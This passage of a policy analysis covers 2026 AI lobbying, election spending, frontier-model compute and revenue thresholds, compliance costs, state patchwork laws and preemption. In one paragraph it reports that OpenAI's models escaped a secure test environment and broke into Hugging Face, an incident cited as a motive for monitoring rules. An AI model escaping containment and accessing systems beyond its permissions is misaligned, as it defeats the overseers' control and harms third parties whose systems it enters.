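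Both networks then largely stayed out of the general election. Only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general-election races, and Leading the Future still had $34 million in late October. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) quotes Sledge as writing that the industry had "dramatically throttled back" once the public's hostility became clear. Another explanation is that Leading the Future considered primaries a better use of money because candidates are less well known then, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

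Voters elected at least 39 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates and 10 of Public First's 17. These totals are a poor measure of influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. It lost most of its riskier races, including the Senate race in South Carolina, where groups linked to it spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham. Public First may have gained more from its fewer winners, who include Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law.

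Yandle's theory doesn't predict these alliances very well. Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman funded the same network, though the firm speaks for start-ups and Brockman helps run one of the two or three leading developers. Under the theory, they should have been on opposite sides of a fight over rules that protect the leaders.

Public First seems to fit the theory better. Yandle later described a "cooperative" pattern, in which bootleggers fund the Baptists' organisations. But Amodei and his colleagues may be Baptists themselves, donating because they believe in regulation, and the donations would look the same either way.

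Brockman's donations also conflict with his company's statements. In June the network he funded helped defeat the legislator who wrote the RAISE Act. A few weeks later Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, welcomed New York's legislation as part of a common national baseline. Brockman's donations are not company policy, and he backed out of giving another $25 million in September, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Still, a New York legislator who wanted to know whether OpenAI's leaders would punish the sponsor of a safety bill had reason to give the spending more weight than the company's blog posts.

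### Why did OpenAI change sides?

People have offered three explanations for OpenAI's shift. The company may be seeking protection from competitors, its leaders may have become more worried about the technology, or it may be accepting mild rules to avoid harsh ones.

Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the additions OpenAI wanted in California would force newer developers to spend more on staff and monitoring, which could create a "moat" around established companies. Kimura also thought the protections might be necessary, though he sells AI controls and might gain from the rules himself. OpenAI had already paid for such safeguards, which it said had required "substantial engineering work" and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A law that made competitors do the same would therefore remove a disadvantage for OpenAI.

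Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that lobby for new regulations while asking for antitrust exemptions (Thomas, 2026, *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development*).

SB 53's full duties apply only to companies with at least $500 million in revenue, and OpenAI wants federal rules to spare start-ups as well. The competitors that would bear compliance costs are mostly Google, Meta, xAI and Anthropic, which can afford them. The rules could hurt a company approaching the threshold, but that seems too small a benefit to explain so much lobbying.

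Worry about the technology is a plausible motive for OpenAI. In July, during an internal test, its models escaped a secure environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A month later, OpenAI asked California to require monitoring aimed at this kind of incident.

But OpenAI's shift began before it disclosed the breach on 21 July. It proposed compulsory evaluations in early June. The same month, it published a blueprint for a national law based on the Californian, New York and Illinois measures, including independent audits, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. Lehane praised the state laws on 15 July. The breach may therefore explain why OpenAI asked for more in August and September, but not why it first changed direction. Lehane attributed the later endorsements to a recent jump in AI capabilities.

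A company that sincerely wants safety may also want a law that binds its competitors. Suppose monitoring costs each of two developers $300 million a year. Monitoring by either developer saves each of them $200 million in expected losses, because a disaster at either would bring lawsuits and restrictions on the whole industry. If both monitor, each gains $100 million. But a developer that monitors alone spends $300 million to save itself $200 million, so neither will start without a law.

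Anthropic gave a similar reason for supporting SB 53, warning that competition could tempt developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. Brian Fitzpatrick, a Republican congressman, also thought that AI companies wanted rules because none would accept limits alone, according to CBS News' *GOP Rep. Fitzpatrick warns of a "very, very dangerous place*. (He added that no industry had ever asked Congress for regulation before, but Philip Morris supported the Tobacco Control Act.)

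The remaining explanation is fear of worse regulation, which the R Street Institute also gives as one reason that companies try to shape regulation. By late 2026, the bills a developer might fear included the Sanders and Casar bill to pause advanced AI. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of a powerful system after a serious incident, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes another bill, which would require developers to submit their most powerful models to the National Security Agency for a 30-day review before release. The agency could extend the review by another 30 days, and deployment would generally depend on following its recommendations.

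Fear of harsh rules can explain both OpenAI's earlier opposition and its later support. Suppose a mild law would cost a developer $200 million a year, and a harsh law that replaced it would cost $2 billion a year. Before the backlash, a harsh law is unlikely, but passing a mild one makes it easier for campaigners to win a harsh one later. After the backlash, a harsh law is likely unless a mild one satisfies enough legislators.

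| | Chance of a harsh law | Expected yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Before the backlash, mild bill fails | 2% | $40 million |
| Before the backlash, mild bill passes | 5% | $290 million |
| After the backlash, mild bill fails | 40% | $800 million |
| After the backlash, mild bill passes | 15% | $470 million |

The developer should fight the mild bill before the backlash and support it afterwards, even though the bill is unchanged and does not affect the developer's rivals. The figures are invented, but they show how OpenAI could have changed sides without changing its aims. The example fits 2026, when heavier rules had become a real prospect, better than 2025. According to Transformer, SB 53's industry opponents complained in 2025 about needless paperwork, trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws, so fear of heavier rules may not have been their main reason for opposing it.

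The timing of OpenAI's national campaign is also consistent with this. In September Lehane urged Congress to act before it adjourned, so any law would have come from the Republican Congress rather than the next one. After the Democrats won, Representative Lori Trahan began reworking the FRONTIER Act without her Republican co-author's agreement. According to Lau and colleagues, her version would expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors.

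Fear of harsher rules therefore seems the best explanation for OpenAI's change, though it explains the August request to California less well. California's law was already in force, and OpenAI asked for more than the state was demanding. Concern about the July breach probably contributed to that request, and a wish to look responsible might have too. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, according to The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

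Anthropic began supporting legislation before the 2026 incidents and most of the backlash, so neither can explain its support. But when it endorsed SB 53, it said the choice was between developing rules "thoughtfully today or reactively tomorrow", which sounds like both sincere concern and fear of worse rules later.

### Do the leaders prefer audits to liability?

Sceptics point out that leading developers ask for audits much more often than they ask for liability, which would make them pay for the harm their products cause. In a Townhall column, Erick Erickson notes that Amodei's September essay on slowing AI development called for outside audits but did not mention product liability. Because Erickson says that Anthropic's own model, Claude, wrote nearly all of the column, its argument needs to be judged on its merits.

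The arithmetic behind it is sound. Suppose an audit costs $5 million a year regardless of the developer's size, while liability costs 0.5% of revenue on average.

| Yearly revenue | Audit | Liability |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $5 million (25% of revenue) | $100,000 |
| $500 million | $5 million (1%) | $2.5 million |
| $20 billion | $5 million (0.025%) | $100 million |

If legislators choose audits, the largest developer would save $95 million a year, but the audits would ruin the smallest. If the law exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue, the smallest developer would pay nothing, and audits would cost the smallest covered company 1% of its revenue. So audits strongly favour the largest developers only when the law covers every developer.

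The largest developer would prefer the audit even if it had no competitors, because $5 million is less than $100 million. A company's preference for audits is therefore weak evidence that it wants to exclude rivals and better evidence that it wants to avoid paying for accidents, which might concern the public just as much.

OpenAI's record on liability is mixed. It testified in favour of a state bill that would limit developers' liability for catastrophic harm, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*. But its June blueprint included liability and rejected "blanket safe harbors" (general protection from lawsuits for companies that follow the rules), though the word "blanket" leaves room for narrower protection. Its support for audits is recent. In 2025 it lobbied against SB 53 while the bill still required them.

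Zuckerberg doesn't fit the claim. In September 2026 he argued that competition and "significant" liability already gave developers enough reason to be careful, as Thomas reported for Reuters. Weeks earlier Meta, without admitting wrongdoing, had agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle state lawsuits alleging that it designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children. Zuckerberg therefore preferred liability to a regulator even though he knew how expensive liability could be. One possible reason is that courts usually act years after a product's release, while a regulator could delay the release.

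## Size thresholds in frontier AI laws and the cost of complying

American frontier safety laws usually use two tests to decide which companies they cover. One is the amount of computation a company used to train a model, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). The other is the company's size, measured by its revenue or its spending on AI. The heaviest duties apply only to companies that meet both tests, so a low computation threshold may do little harm to small firms if the size threshold is high.

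### Which companies the laws cover

California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act are in force, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The FRONTIER Act is still a bill. Obernolte released an early version in June 2026 as part of a longer discussion draft and introduced the Act on 23 July. The table gives the bill's terms as introduced, taken from the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

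| Law or bill | Computation | Company size for full duties | Main duties | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over $500 million revenue in a year | Publish a safety framework and model reports; report serious incidents | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over $500 million revenue in a year | Similar to SB 53, with faster incident reports | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
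| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Over 10^25 FLOP | None | Test models, reduce severe risks, report serious incidents, protect models from theft | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is greater |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending in three years | Publish a safety framework, hire a yearly auditor, register with the government | $1 million per violation per day |
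| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over $5 billion revenue and at least $10 billion AI spending in three years | The same, plus a licensed verifier that reports at least every six months | $1 million per violation per day |

Illinois's SB 315 is a similar measure. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that it will also require frontier developers to hire independent auditors. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the federal version from June closely followed all three state measures.

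A small company that trains a very large model still has some duties. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, SB 53 requires any frontier developer to report a serious incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it presents an imminent threat. The FRONTIER Act would give the company 72 hours to report an incident, and would also require it to publish a report on each new model.

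These laws cover few companies. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number of American firms building frontier systems at five to ten. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI probably meet SB 53's two tests and the FRONTIER Act's tests for very large developers. The law firm McGuireWoods advised that most companies using AI in their daily work would have no duties under the June version's frontier rules. The EU's lower threshold covers more models. By mid-2025, the research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, though several came from the same developers.

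The FRONTIER Act's middle tier is the most likely to affect new competitors. In the June draft, it covered developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By July the revenue threshold was $50 million over three years, combined with $1 billion in spending.

Suppose a new developer has spent $1.2 billion on AI over three years and earned $60 million. Neither California's law nor the June version would require it to have a safety framework. The FRONTIER Act would require the framework, a yearly audit and registration. A developer that had spent the same amount but earned $40 million would face none of these requirements. The July version therefore covers a well-funded challenger much sooner, although a company that can spend $1.2 billion on AI can probably afford an auditor.

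### What compliance might cost

Good estimates of the cost are scarce. Nathan Calvin roughly estimated that complying with SB 1047, which required more than SB 53 does, would cost a single-digit percentage of training costs. The extra cost of SB 53 may be small, since Anthropic said the leading developers already did most of what it requires.

The FRONTIER Act would require more work. A large developer would have to open its records, systems and staff to an auditor every year and publish a redacted copy of the report. At least every three months, it would also have to send the Commerce Department a summary of the dangers from models it uses internally, unless the government agreed to another schedule. A very large developer would also have to answer each report from its verifier within 14 days, then wait up to seven days for the verifier's opinion on that answer. It would have to send the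 department its own report within 30 days of receiving the verifier's report. A company would need permanent staff to meet these deadlines.

Suppose a large developer employs 15 people for this work at $400,000 each, pays an auditor $3 million and spends $1 million on lawyers and fees, for a total of $10 million a year. The next table compares that with a cheaper and a more expensive case, for a company with $500 million in revenue that trains one $1 billion model a year.

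| Yearly cost | Share of revenue | Share of training cost |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| $10 million | 2% | 1% |
| $50 million | 10% | 5% |

The last row applies a rate within Calvin's range to the $1 billion training run. For a company with $500 million in revenue and a 20% profit margin, a $50 million compliance cost would halve profit. But a company with that revenue and a $1 billion training bill is already losing money, and its investors cover the difference. Compliance would add at most 5% to the training cost they finance. That might deter some of them, but the cost of training is a far bigger barrier.

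Size thresholds exempt the companies below them, but the smallest companies above them are still at some disadvantage because the same compliance cost takes a larger share of their revenue. A developer with $50 billion in revenue could pay a $10 million compliance cost with 0.02% of it.

Delay should matter less under these laws than it did under the drug laws, because none of them generally makes a developer wait for permission before releasing a model. The FRONTIER Act would let a developer publish its report on the day of release. But it would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, and the order would take effect as soon as the developer received it. This power would apply to frontier developers of every size. A company with only one model could lose all its revenue, while Google would still have its other businesses.

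Fixed fines also take a larger share of smaller companies' revenue. At $1 million a day, a 100-day violation would cost up to $100 million, which is 20% of annual revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 0.2% for one that earns $50 billion. The EU's fine is more even because it is a percentage of revenue, and its €15 million minimum exceeds 3% of revenue only for companies that earn less than €500 million.

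### When computing gets cheaper

If the price of computation halved every two years, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost $12.5 million in six years, and many more companies could reach a threshold set in FLOP. Because SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act also have a test based on company size, a small company that reached the FLOP threshold would have to report on its models and on serious incidents, but would not need a safety framework or an auditor.

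A bill proposed by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal has no company-size threshold and so would offer no such protection. It would require government testing for any developer of a model above 10^26 FLOP. The Energy Department could suggest a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Since Congress rarely acts quickly on AI, the 10^26 threshold could stay in place long enough to cover many ordinary companies.

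The FRONTIER Act would require Commerce officials to review the thresholds at least every two years. They could raise the thresholds, exempting more companies, but not lower them. This partly addresses the fear that regulators will gradually extend a law to small companies. Congress could still extend it, as the change between June and July shows.

Ball and Ramakrishnan think that computation is a poor measure of danger. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model released in 2024, could outperform many frontier models in mathematics and coding, yet it almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold. Developers had found that a model could perform better if they gave it more computation when answering a question, which a threshold for training computation doesn't count. A threshold low enough to cover such models would also cover many harmless ones.

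Even measuring the computation is difficult. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model, after abandoning an attempt that used 3 × 10^25. The model is above the American threshold only if the failed attempt counts, which would bring the total to 1.1 × 10^26. Ball and Ramakrishnan list similar problems with the computation that developers use to generate artificial training data. A start-up near the threshold would need expert advice just to learn whether the law applied to it.

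Their solution is to regulate companies according to how much they spend on AI research or computing each year. Such a law would cover a low-revenue company with a dangerous model, and cheaper chips would not bring small companies under it. The FRONTIER Act partly follows this approach by considering spending as well as computation. But it counts money spent on security and safety testing towards its $1 billion threshold, so a careful developer would reach it slightly sooner than a careless one.

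### Companies that stay below the threshold

A threshold can also discourage growth. The best-known evidence comes from France, where many labour laws apply only to firms with at least 50 employees. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, studied French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found an unusually large number just below that size. Using a model of how firms choose their size, they estimated that the laws cost firms as much as a 2.3% tax on labour would.

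In their model, though, small firms were the main winners. Larger firms hired fewer people, which held down wages, and small firms could hire at the lower wage without paying for the regulations. Workers lost the most, and large firms lost too. This is evidence against the idea that rules with size thresholds must favour the largest firms, although the French economy as a whole paid for the small firms' gain. (The same mechanism is unlikely to help AI start-ups much, because a $10 million duty would hardly reduce what the leaders spend on chips.)

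AI developers have less reason to stay small than French firms did. In the earlier example, a company with a 20% profit margin makes $100 million just below the $500 million threshold. Once it crosses and pays $10 million a year for compliance, it needs $550 million in revenue to make the same profit:

$550 million × 0.20 − $10 million = $100 million

The company would be better off just below the threshold than with revenue between $500 million and $550 million. Growing through that range would take about two years if its revenue rose by 5% a year, but only about seven weeks if its revenue doubled every year. An AI company growing that fast would be foolish to turn away customers to avoid seven weeks of lower profit.

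A developer could avoid the 10^26 FLOP threshold by stopping training at 9.9 × 10^25, and might lose very little in quality. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that regulators might respond by investigating training runs, which would add to everyone's costs. As long as better models require far more than 10^26 FLOP, the leading developers seem less likely to stop short than a company whose best model would barely cross the threshold.

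### Fine-tuning someone else's model

Many companies fine-tune an open-weight model rather than train a large model from scratch. Fine-tuning means training a model a little more for a particular purpose. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on its own records to summarise patients' notes.

The FRONTIER Act is unclear about whether this would make the hospital a frontier developer. It counts both the original training run and any later fine-tuning "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model" toward a model's total computation. SB 53 uses almost the same words. If the original run used 3 × 10^26 FLOP and the hospital added 10^21, the total would be far above the threshold, even though the hospital contributed less than a thousandth of 1%. The law might count the hospital as a developer of the new model, or it might count the original run only for a company that carried it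 out, which seems closer to the sponsors' aim. Scott Franklin, one of the bill's Republican sponsors, said it focused only on a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

Even on the broad reading, the size test would exempt most hospitals from the audit. They would still have to publish a report on the model and could face daily fines if they didn't. Some might rent a closed model from a leading developer instead, in which case the badly drafted definition would slightly benefit the leading developers.

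The European Commission has a clearer rule. Its 2025 guidelines generally treat a company that modifies a model as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, that is 10^26 FLOP. Almost no company that fine-tunes a model uses close to that much. Congress could copy this rule, which would protect small companies more than raising the revenue threshold again.

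### The dispute over 10^25

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei published a second essay calling for federal safety legislation. David Sacks replied the same day that Anthropic was lobbying to set the threshold for frontier models at 10^25 FLOP, about a hundredth of what leading models use. He said the effect would be "sweeping in as many smaller models and companies as possible", according to OhmyNews' *AI 속도조절론의 속내는 '인류 보호'가 아닌 경쟁자 제거?*, a South Korean commentary that shares his suspicion. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he also repeated the argument that fixed compliance costs burden small developers more.

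In his October complaint about Anthropic's draft bill, Sacks accepted that some of its ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies, according to 24/7 Wall St.

In June, Anthropic published a framework for federal legislation that would cover a developer only if it had trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development, according to Quartz (2026). A start-up that had trained such a model but had $20 million in revenue would have no duties under the framework, provided it spent less than $1 billion on AI research and development.

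Whether Sacks is right about start-ups depends on whether the draft bill kept the framework's size test, which he does not mention in the passages OhmyNews quotes. An Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that the bill represented the framework's proposals, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The law firm Baker Botts, in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), also says that the draft turns the framework's ideas into a bill, but it attributes the size test only to the framework. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, calls the draft a modified version of the FRONTIER Act, which has its own size tests. The test therefore probably survived, but the evidence is indirect.

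Anthropic has done little to clear this up. Anthony Cimino, who leads its work with the federal government, answered critics of the draft in October. He named four main criticisms, none of them about the computation threshold. They concerned state laws, the power to block models, how much harm counts as catastrophic, and whether the draft reflected the summer's incidents.

The size test matters because a 10^25 FLOP training run is no longer very expensive. If a 10^27 run costs $1 billion and the price per operation is the same, a 10^25 run costs $10 million, which many start-ups could raise. A bill that used only the 10^25 threshold could cover these start-ups and subject them to the draft's requirements for testing, reporting and outside evaluations.

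To see which models a 10^25 threshold would add, one can estimate training computation with a common rule of thumb:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers that a developer adjusts during training, and tokens are the pieces of text it trains on. Meta trained its open-weight Llama 3.1 405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the estimate is 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25. Epoch AI estimates around 2 × 10^25 for OpenAI's GPT-4. Both fall between Anthropic's threshold and the American laws' 10^26, so the gap includes some of the best models of 2023 and 2024. DeepSeek-V3, a strong open Chinese model from 2024, used 37 billion parameters for each token and 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24, below both thresholds.

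Sacks wrote that a start-up or other business that fine-tuned an open-weight 10^25 model "presumably inherits the full weight of the regime". The word "presumably" suggests that he was also inferring this effect from the draft. A company that fine-tuned Llama 3.1 405B, for example, would be in that position if the draft counted the original training run and had no size test. With the framework's size test, only a large company would be.

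If the size test were kept, the lower threshold would mainly affect mid-sized companies. For example, a software company that sells $600 million of AI products a year and trains its own model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP would have no duties under SB 53, but Anthropic's framework would cover it. A $10 million annual compliance cost would be 1.7% of that revenue. Such a company is smaller than the leading developers but could become a competitor.

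There is a reasonable safety argument for covering that company. Ball and Ramakrishnan's example of o1-mini suggests that a model can be capable without much training computation, and the size test already protects small firms. A threshold of 10^27, which OhmyNews suggests would be enough to regulate frontier companies, could exempt some of them if leading models use about that much computation and some fall just below it.

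The lower threshold would also do little to help Anthropic against its main rivals, because they already train models above 10^26. Sacks's argument is strong against a 10^25 threshold alone but much weaker against the combination Anthropic proposed in June.

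## Whether differing state laws favour large developers

Each American state can pass its own AI laws, so a company that sells across the country may have to follow many of them. Critics call this a patchwork. An article in Fortune (2026) argues that the patchwork helps the companies the laws are meant to restrain, because technology giants can afford lawyers for every state while start-ups face "an insurmountable barrier to entry".

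### Bills and laws

Most state AI bills fail. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counted 1,208 bills in 2025, of which 144 became law, and 634 bills and 99 laws in 2024. CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) gives slightly lower figures for 2025, 1,134 bills and 131 laws, perhaps because they come from a list last updated in July. (CCIA is a trade group that lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive.) On either count for 2025, there were more than eight times as many bills as new laws, so using the number of bills to measure the burden on business greatly overstates how many new laws there are.

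Many of the bills also aren't aimed at private companies. IAPP (2026), a privacy professionals' association, reports that the National Conference of State Legislatures tracked 589 bills aimed at the private sector in 2025. That is about half of CCIA's total.

Only a few state laws, chiefly those of California, New York and Illinois, cover frontier developers, and they exempt small companies from most of their duties. Far more laws cover AI products and the businesses that use them. Chatbots were the most common subject in 2026, according to the start-up advocacy group Engine. Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) lists other laws passed that year, including a Maryland act on predatory pricing and data-protection acts in Alabama and Oklahoma that deal with automated decisions. These laws usually apply according to what a product does, so they can cover a three-person company.

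### The arithmetic of a patchwork

Complying with California's rules on automated decisions might cost a business $21,874 to $32,810 in the first year. This rough estimate comes from the state's official assessment, which assumed 240 to 360 hours of programming at $91.14 an hour, according to AEI, a conservative think tank.

Suppose each state's law costs a company $30,000 a year. If every law demands different work, the cost grows with the number of states:

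yearly cost = $30,000 × number of states

If the laws repeat one another, the company can meet the strictest one everywhere. It then pays $30,000 once, plus perhaps $2,000 for a lawyer to check each additional state:

yearly cost = $30,000 + $2,000 × (number of states − 1)

The table also gives the revenue a company would need to cover these costs at a 20% profit margin.

| States with a law | Cost if all differ | Revenue needed | Cost if all repeat | Revenue needed |
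|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $30,000 | $150,000 | $30,000 | $150,000 |
| 5 | $150,000 | $750,000 | $38,000 | $190,000 |
| 20 | $600,000 | $3 million | $68,000 | $340,000 |
| 50 | $1.5 million | $7.5 million | $128,000 | $640,000 |

A company with $2 million in revenue makes a profit of $400,000 before compliance costs. Complying with 20 different state laws would turn that into a $200,000 loss, while complying with 20 similar ones would take about a sixth of the profit. Either would have little effect on a company with $20 billion in revenue.

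The small company could also stop selling in some states. Colorado has about 1.75% of the US population, so a company with $2 million in national revenue might have $35,000 in revenue there and $7,000 in profit. It would do better to leave than to pay $30,000. A company would need about $8.6 million in national revenue for its Colorado profits to cover the cost. A costly law in a small state could therefore leave that state's customers to the larger companies, even if the national market barely changed.

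Laws that contradict each other would be worse, because no single product could satisfy them. A company would have to build two versions and test every update twice.

### Which laws conflict and which repeat

The three frontier laws mostly overlap. A developer that meets the shortest reporting deadline and hires the auditor that Illinois will require from 2028 should satisfy most of what the three laws require. According to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), OpenAI called this "reverse federalism", meaning that a few large states set a standard that the rest of the market follows.

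Privacy laws have developed similarly. Twenty states have comprehensive ones, and most follow Virginia's model, according to Crenshaw (2026) of the US Chamber of Commerce, which wants a federal law. He names California and Maryland as stricter exceptions. A company that sells nationwide therefore must learn about three sets of privacy rules rather than 20.

Laws on automated decisions differ more, although they seldom contradict each other. States may define an AI product or an important decision differently, so a company has to check whether each state's law covers its software. That work is closer to the expensive column in the table, especially for a start-up with no lawyer on staff.

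Clear contradictions between state laws are hard to find. CCIA warns in its paper that companies might have to certify one model for California and another for New York, but it cites no two laws that require this. In December 2026, its president, Matt Schruers, gave the more concrete example of online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they may collect or keep (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). A company could comply with a limit on keeping data by deleting a user's documents after checking them, but a limit on collecting the documents would be a more serious obstacle.

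### Colorado's two laws

In May 2024 Colorado became the first state to pass a comprehensive AI law. It covered "high-risk" systems, which make or substantially influence decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. It required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The law also required risk-management programmes and impact assessments, which are written studies of how a system might harm people.

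The law had no revenue threshold, but it relieved some small deployers of the most expensive duties. According to IAPP, a deployer with fewer than 50 full-time employees could skip the risk programme, the impact assessment and the general notices if it did not train the system on its own data, kept to the uses the developer had disclosed, and gave consumers the developer's impact assessment. The exemption did not cover a small company that developed a hiring tool.

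The 2024 law never took effect. Governor Jared Polis had worried about its complexity when he signed it, and the legislature postponed it from February to June 2026. In April xAI challenged it in court, mainly on free-speech grounds, and the Justice Department moved to join the case. The state agreed to delay enforcement. On 14 May Polis signed a replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, which is due to take effect in January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that xAI might seek to block the new law too.

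The replacement drops the risk programmes and impact assessments. Developers must tell deployers what a system is for, what kinds of data it was trained on, and where it may fail. Deployers must tell people when software materially influences an important decision about them, explain an unfavourable outcome within 30 days, and offer human review where that is "commercially reasonable".

It also drops the relief for small deployers, as the law firm Alston & Bird (2026) points out. A 40-person lender that could have skipped the general notice now has to give one, though a prominent link on its website is enough. Human reviews cost more for companies that reject more people, so large deployers pay more in total. Until 2030, a company normally gets 60 days to correct a violation before the attorney general can sue, if he thinks it can be corrected. This helps companies that can't afford expert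 advice beforehand.

The definitions are more likely to favour large developers. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) excludes a general-purpose chatbot if nobody markets or configures it for important decisions and its usage policy forbids that use. It also exempts a company that supplies a model from the developer's duties if an unrelated company modifies the model for a different use. So if a start-up turns a frontier developer's model into a tool for ranking job applicants, the start-up will probably have to write the documentation. This is reasonable because the start-up knows what its tool does, but it means the smaller firm bears the cost.

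Another clause in Colorado's law helps small firms. It voids contract terms that make one party pay for the other's own unlawful discrimination in these decisions, with an exception that protects developers whose customers misuse their systems. A start-up therefore can't be forced to cover its supplier's liability for the supplier's own discrimination, and a well-known developer can't win a customer by promising to cover the customer's liability.

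Early enforcement may be light. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, enough for two-fifths of one employee.

### Estimates of the cost

Opponents of Colorado's first law could cite a Common Sense Institute study that, according to Crenshaw, projected the state would lose 40,000 jobs and $7 billion in output. Nobody can check that projection against actual results, because the state repealed the law before it took effect.

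Crenshaw reports record concern among small businesses about inconsistent state rules, but surveys of concern don't measure cost, and an owner may worry about laws that turn out not to apply.

The best-known estimate of the cost of differing state laws concerns privacy. ITIF's *50-State Patchwork of Privacy Laws Could Cost $1 Trillion More* (2022) estimates that 50 state laws would cost out-of-state businesses over $1 trillion in ten years, with at least $200 billion of that falling on small businesses. Small businesses make up more than a fifth of the economy on most definitions, so by this estimate their share of the cost, about a fifth, would not be disproportionate.

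The estimate also assumes that every state passes a law, but 20 had done so by January 2026. ITIF estimated that California's law alone would cost businesses outside the state $32 billion a year, out of $98 billion to $112 billion for all the states, according to MediaPost's *Privacy Pastiche*. If Congress copied California's law for the whole country, those businesses would still have to pay for most of what it requires. The saving from a national law therefore depends heavily on how strict it is.

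CCIA's figure of $600 billion is much less useful. It is CCIA's estimate of what the federal government would gain by 2035 if Congress overrode state AI laws, and $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue. To calculate that revenue, CCIA took a Penn Wharton Budget Model forecast that AI will raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035 and credited the entire increase to the removal of state laws. This assumes that AI would add nothing to GDP while those laws remained. If state laws would prevent a tenth of the increase, the extra revenue would be $56 billion.

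The other $39 billion comes from cheaper government contracts. CCIA assumed that AI makes workers 15% more productive and that uniform rules would raise its use by 20%. Multiplying these gives a 3% saving on $1.3 trillion of contracts. CCIA offers no evidence for the 20%. Six months earlier, CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), by the same economist, estimated a total gain of up to $269 billion using different assumptions about productivity and growth. Neither estimate compares the costs for small and large companies, so even an accurate total would not show whether differing state laws entrench large developers.

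### The fight over preemption

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz proposed stopping states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal from a budget bill. According to Alvarez (2025), in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, House Republicans considered adding preemption to the annual defence bill in November. That attempt also failed.

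President Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December. It created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and denied some federal broadband money to states whose laws the administration considers "onerous". An executive order can't repeal a state law, as Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) argued in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (Butler, 2025).

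In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement that would treat a law like Colorado's as overridden wherever it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to override state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

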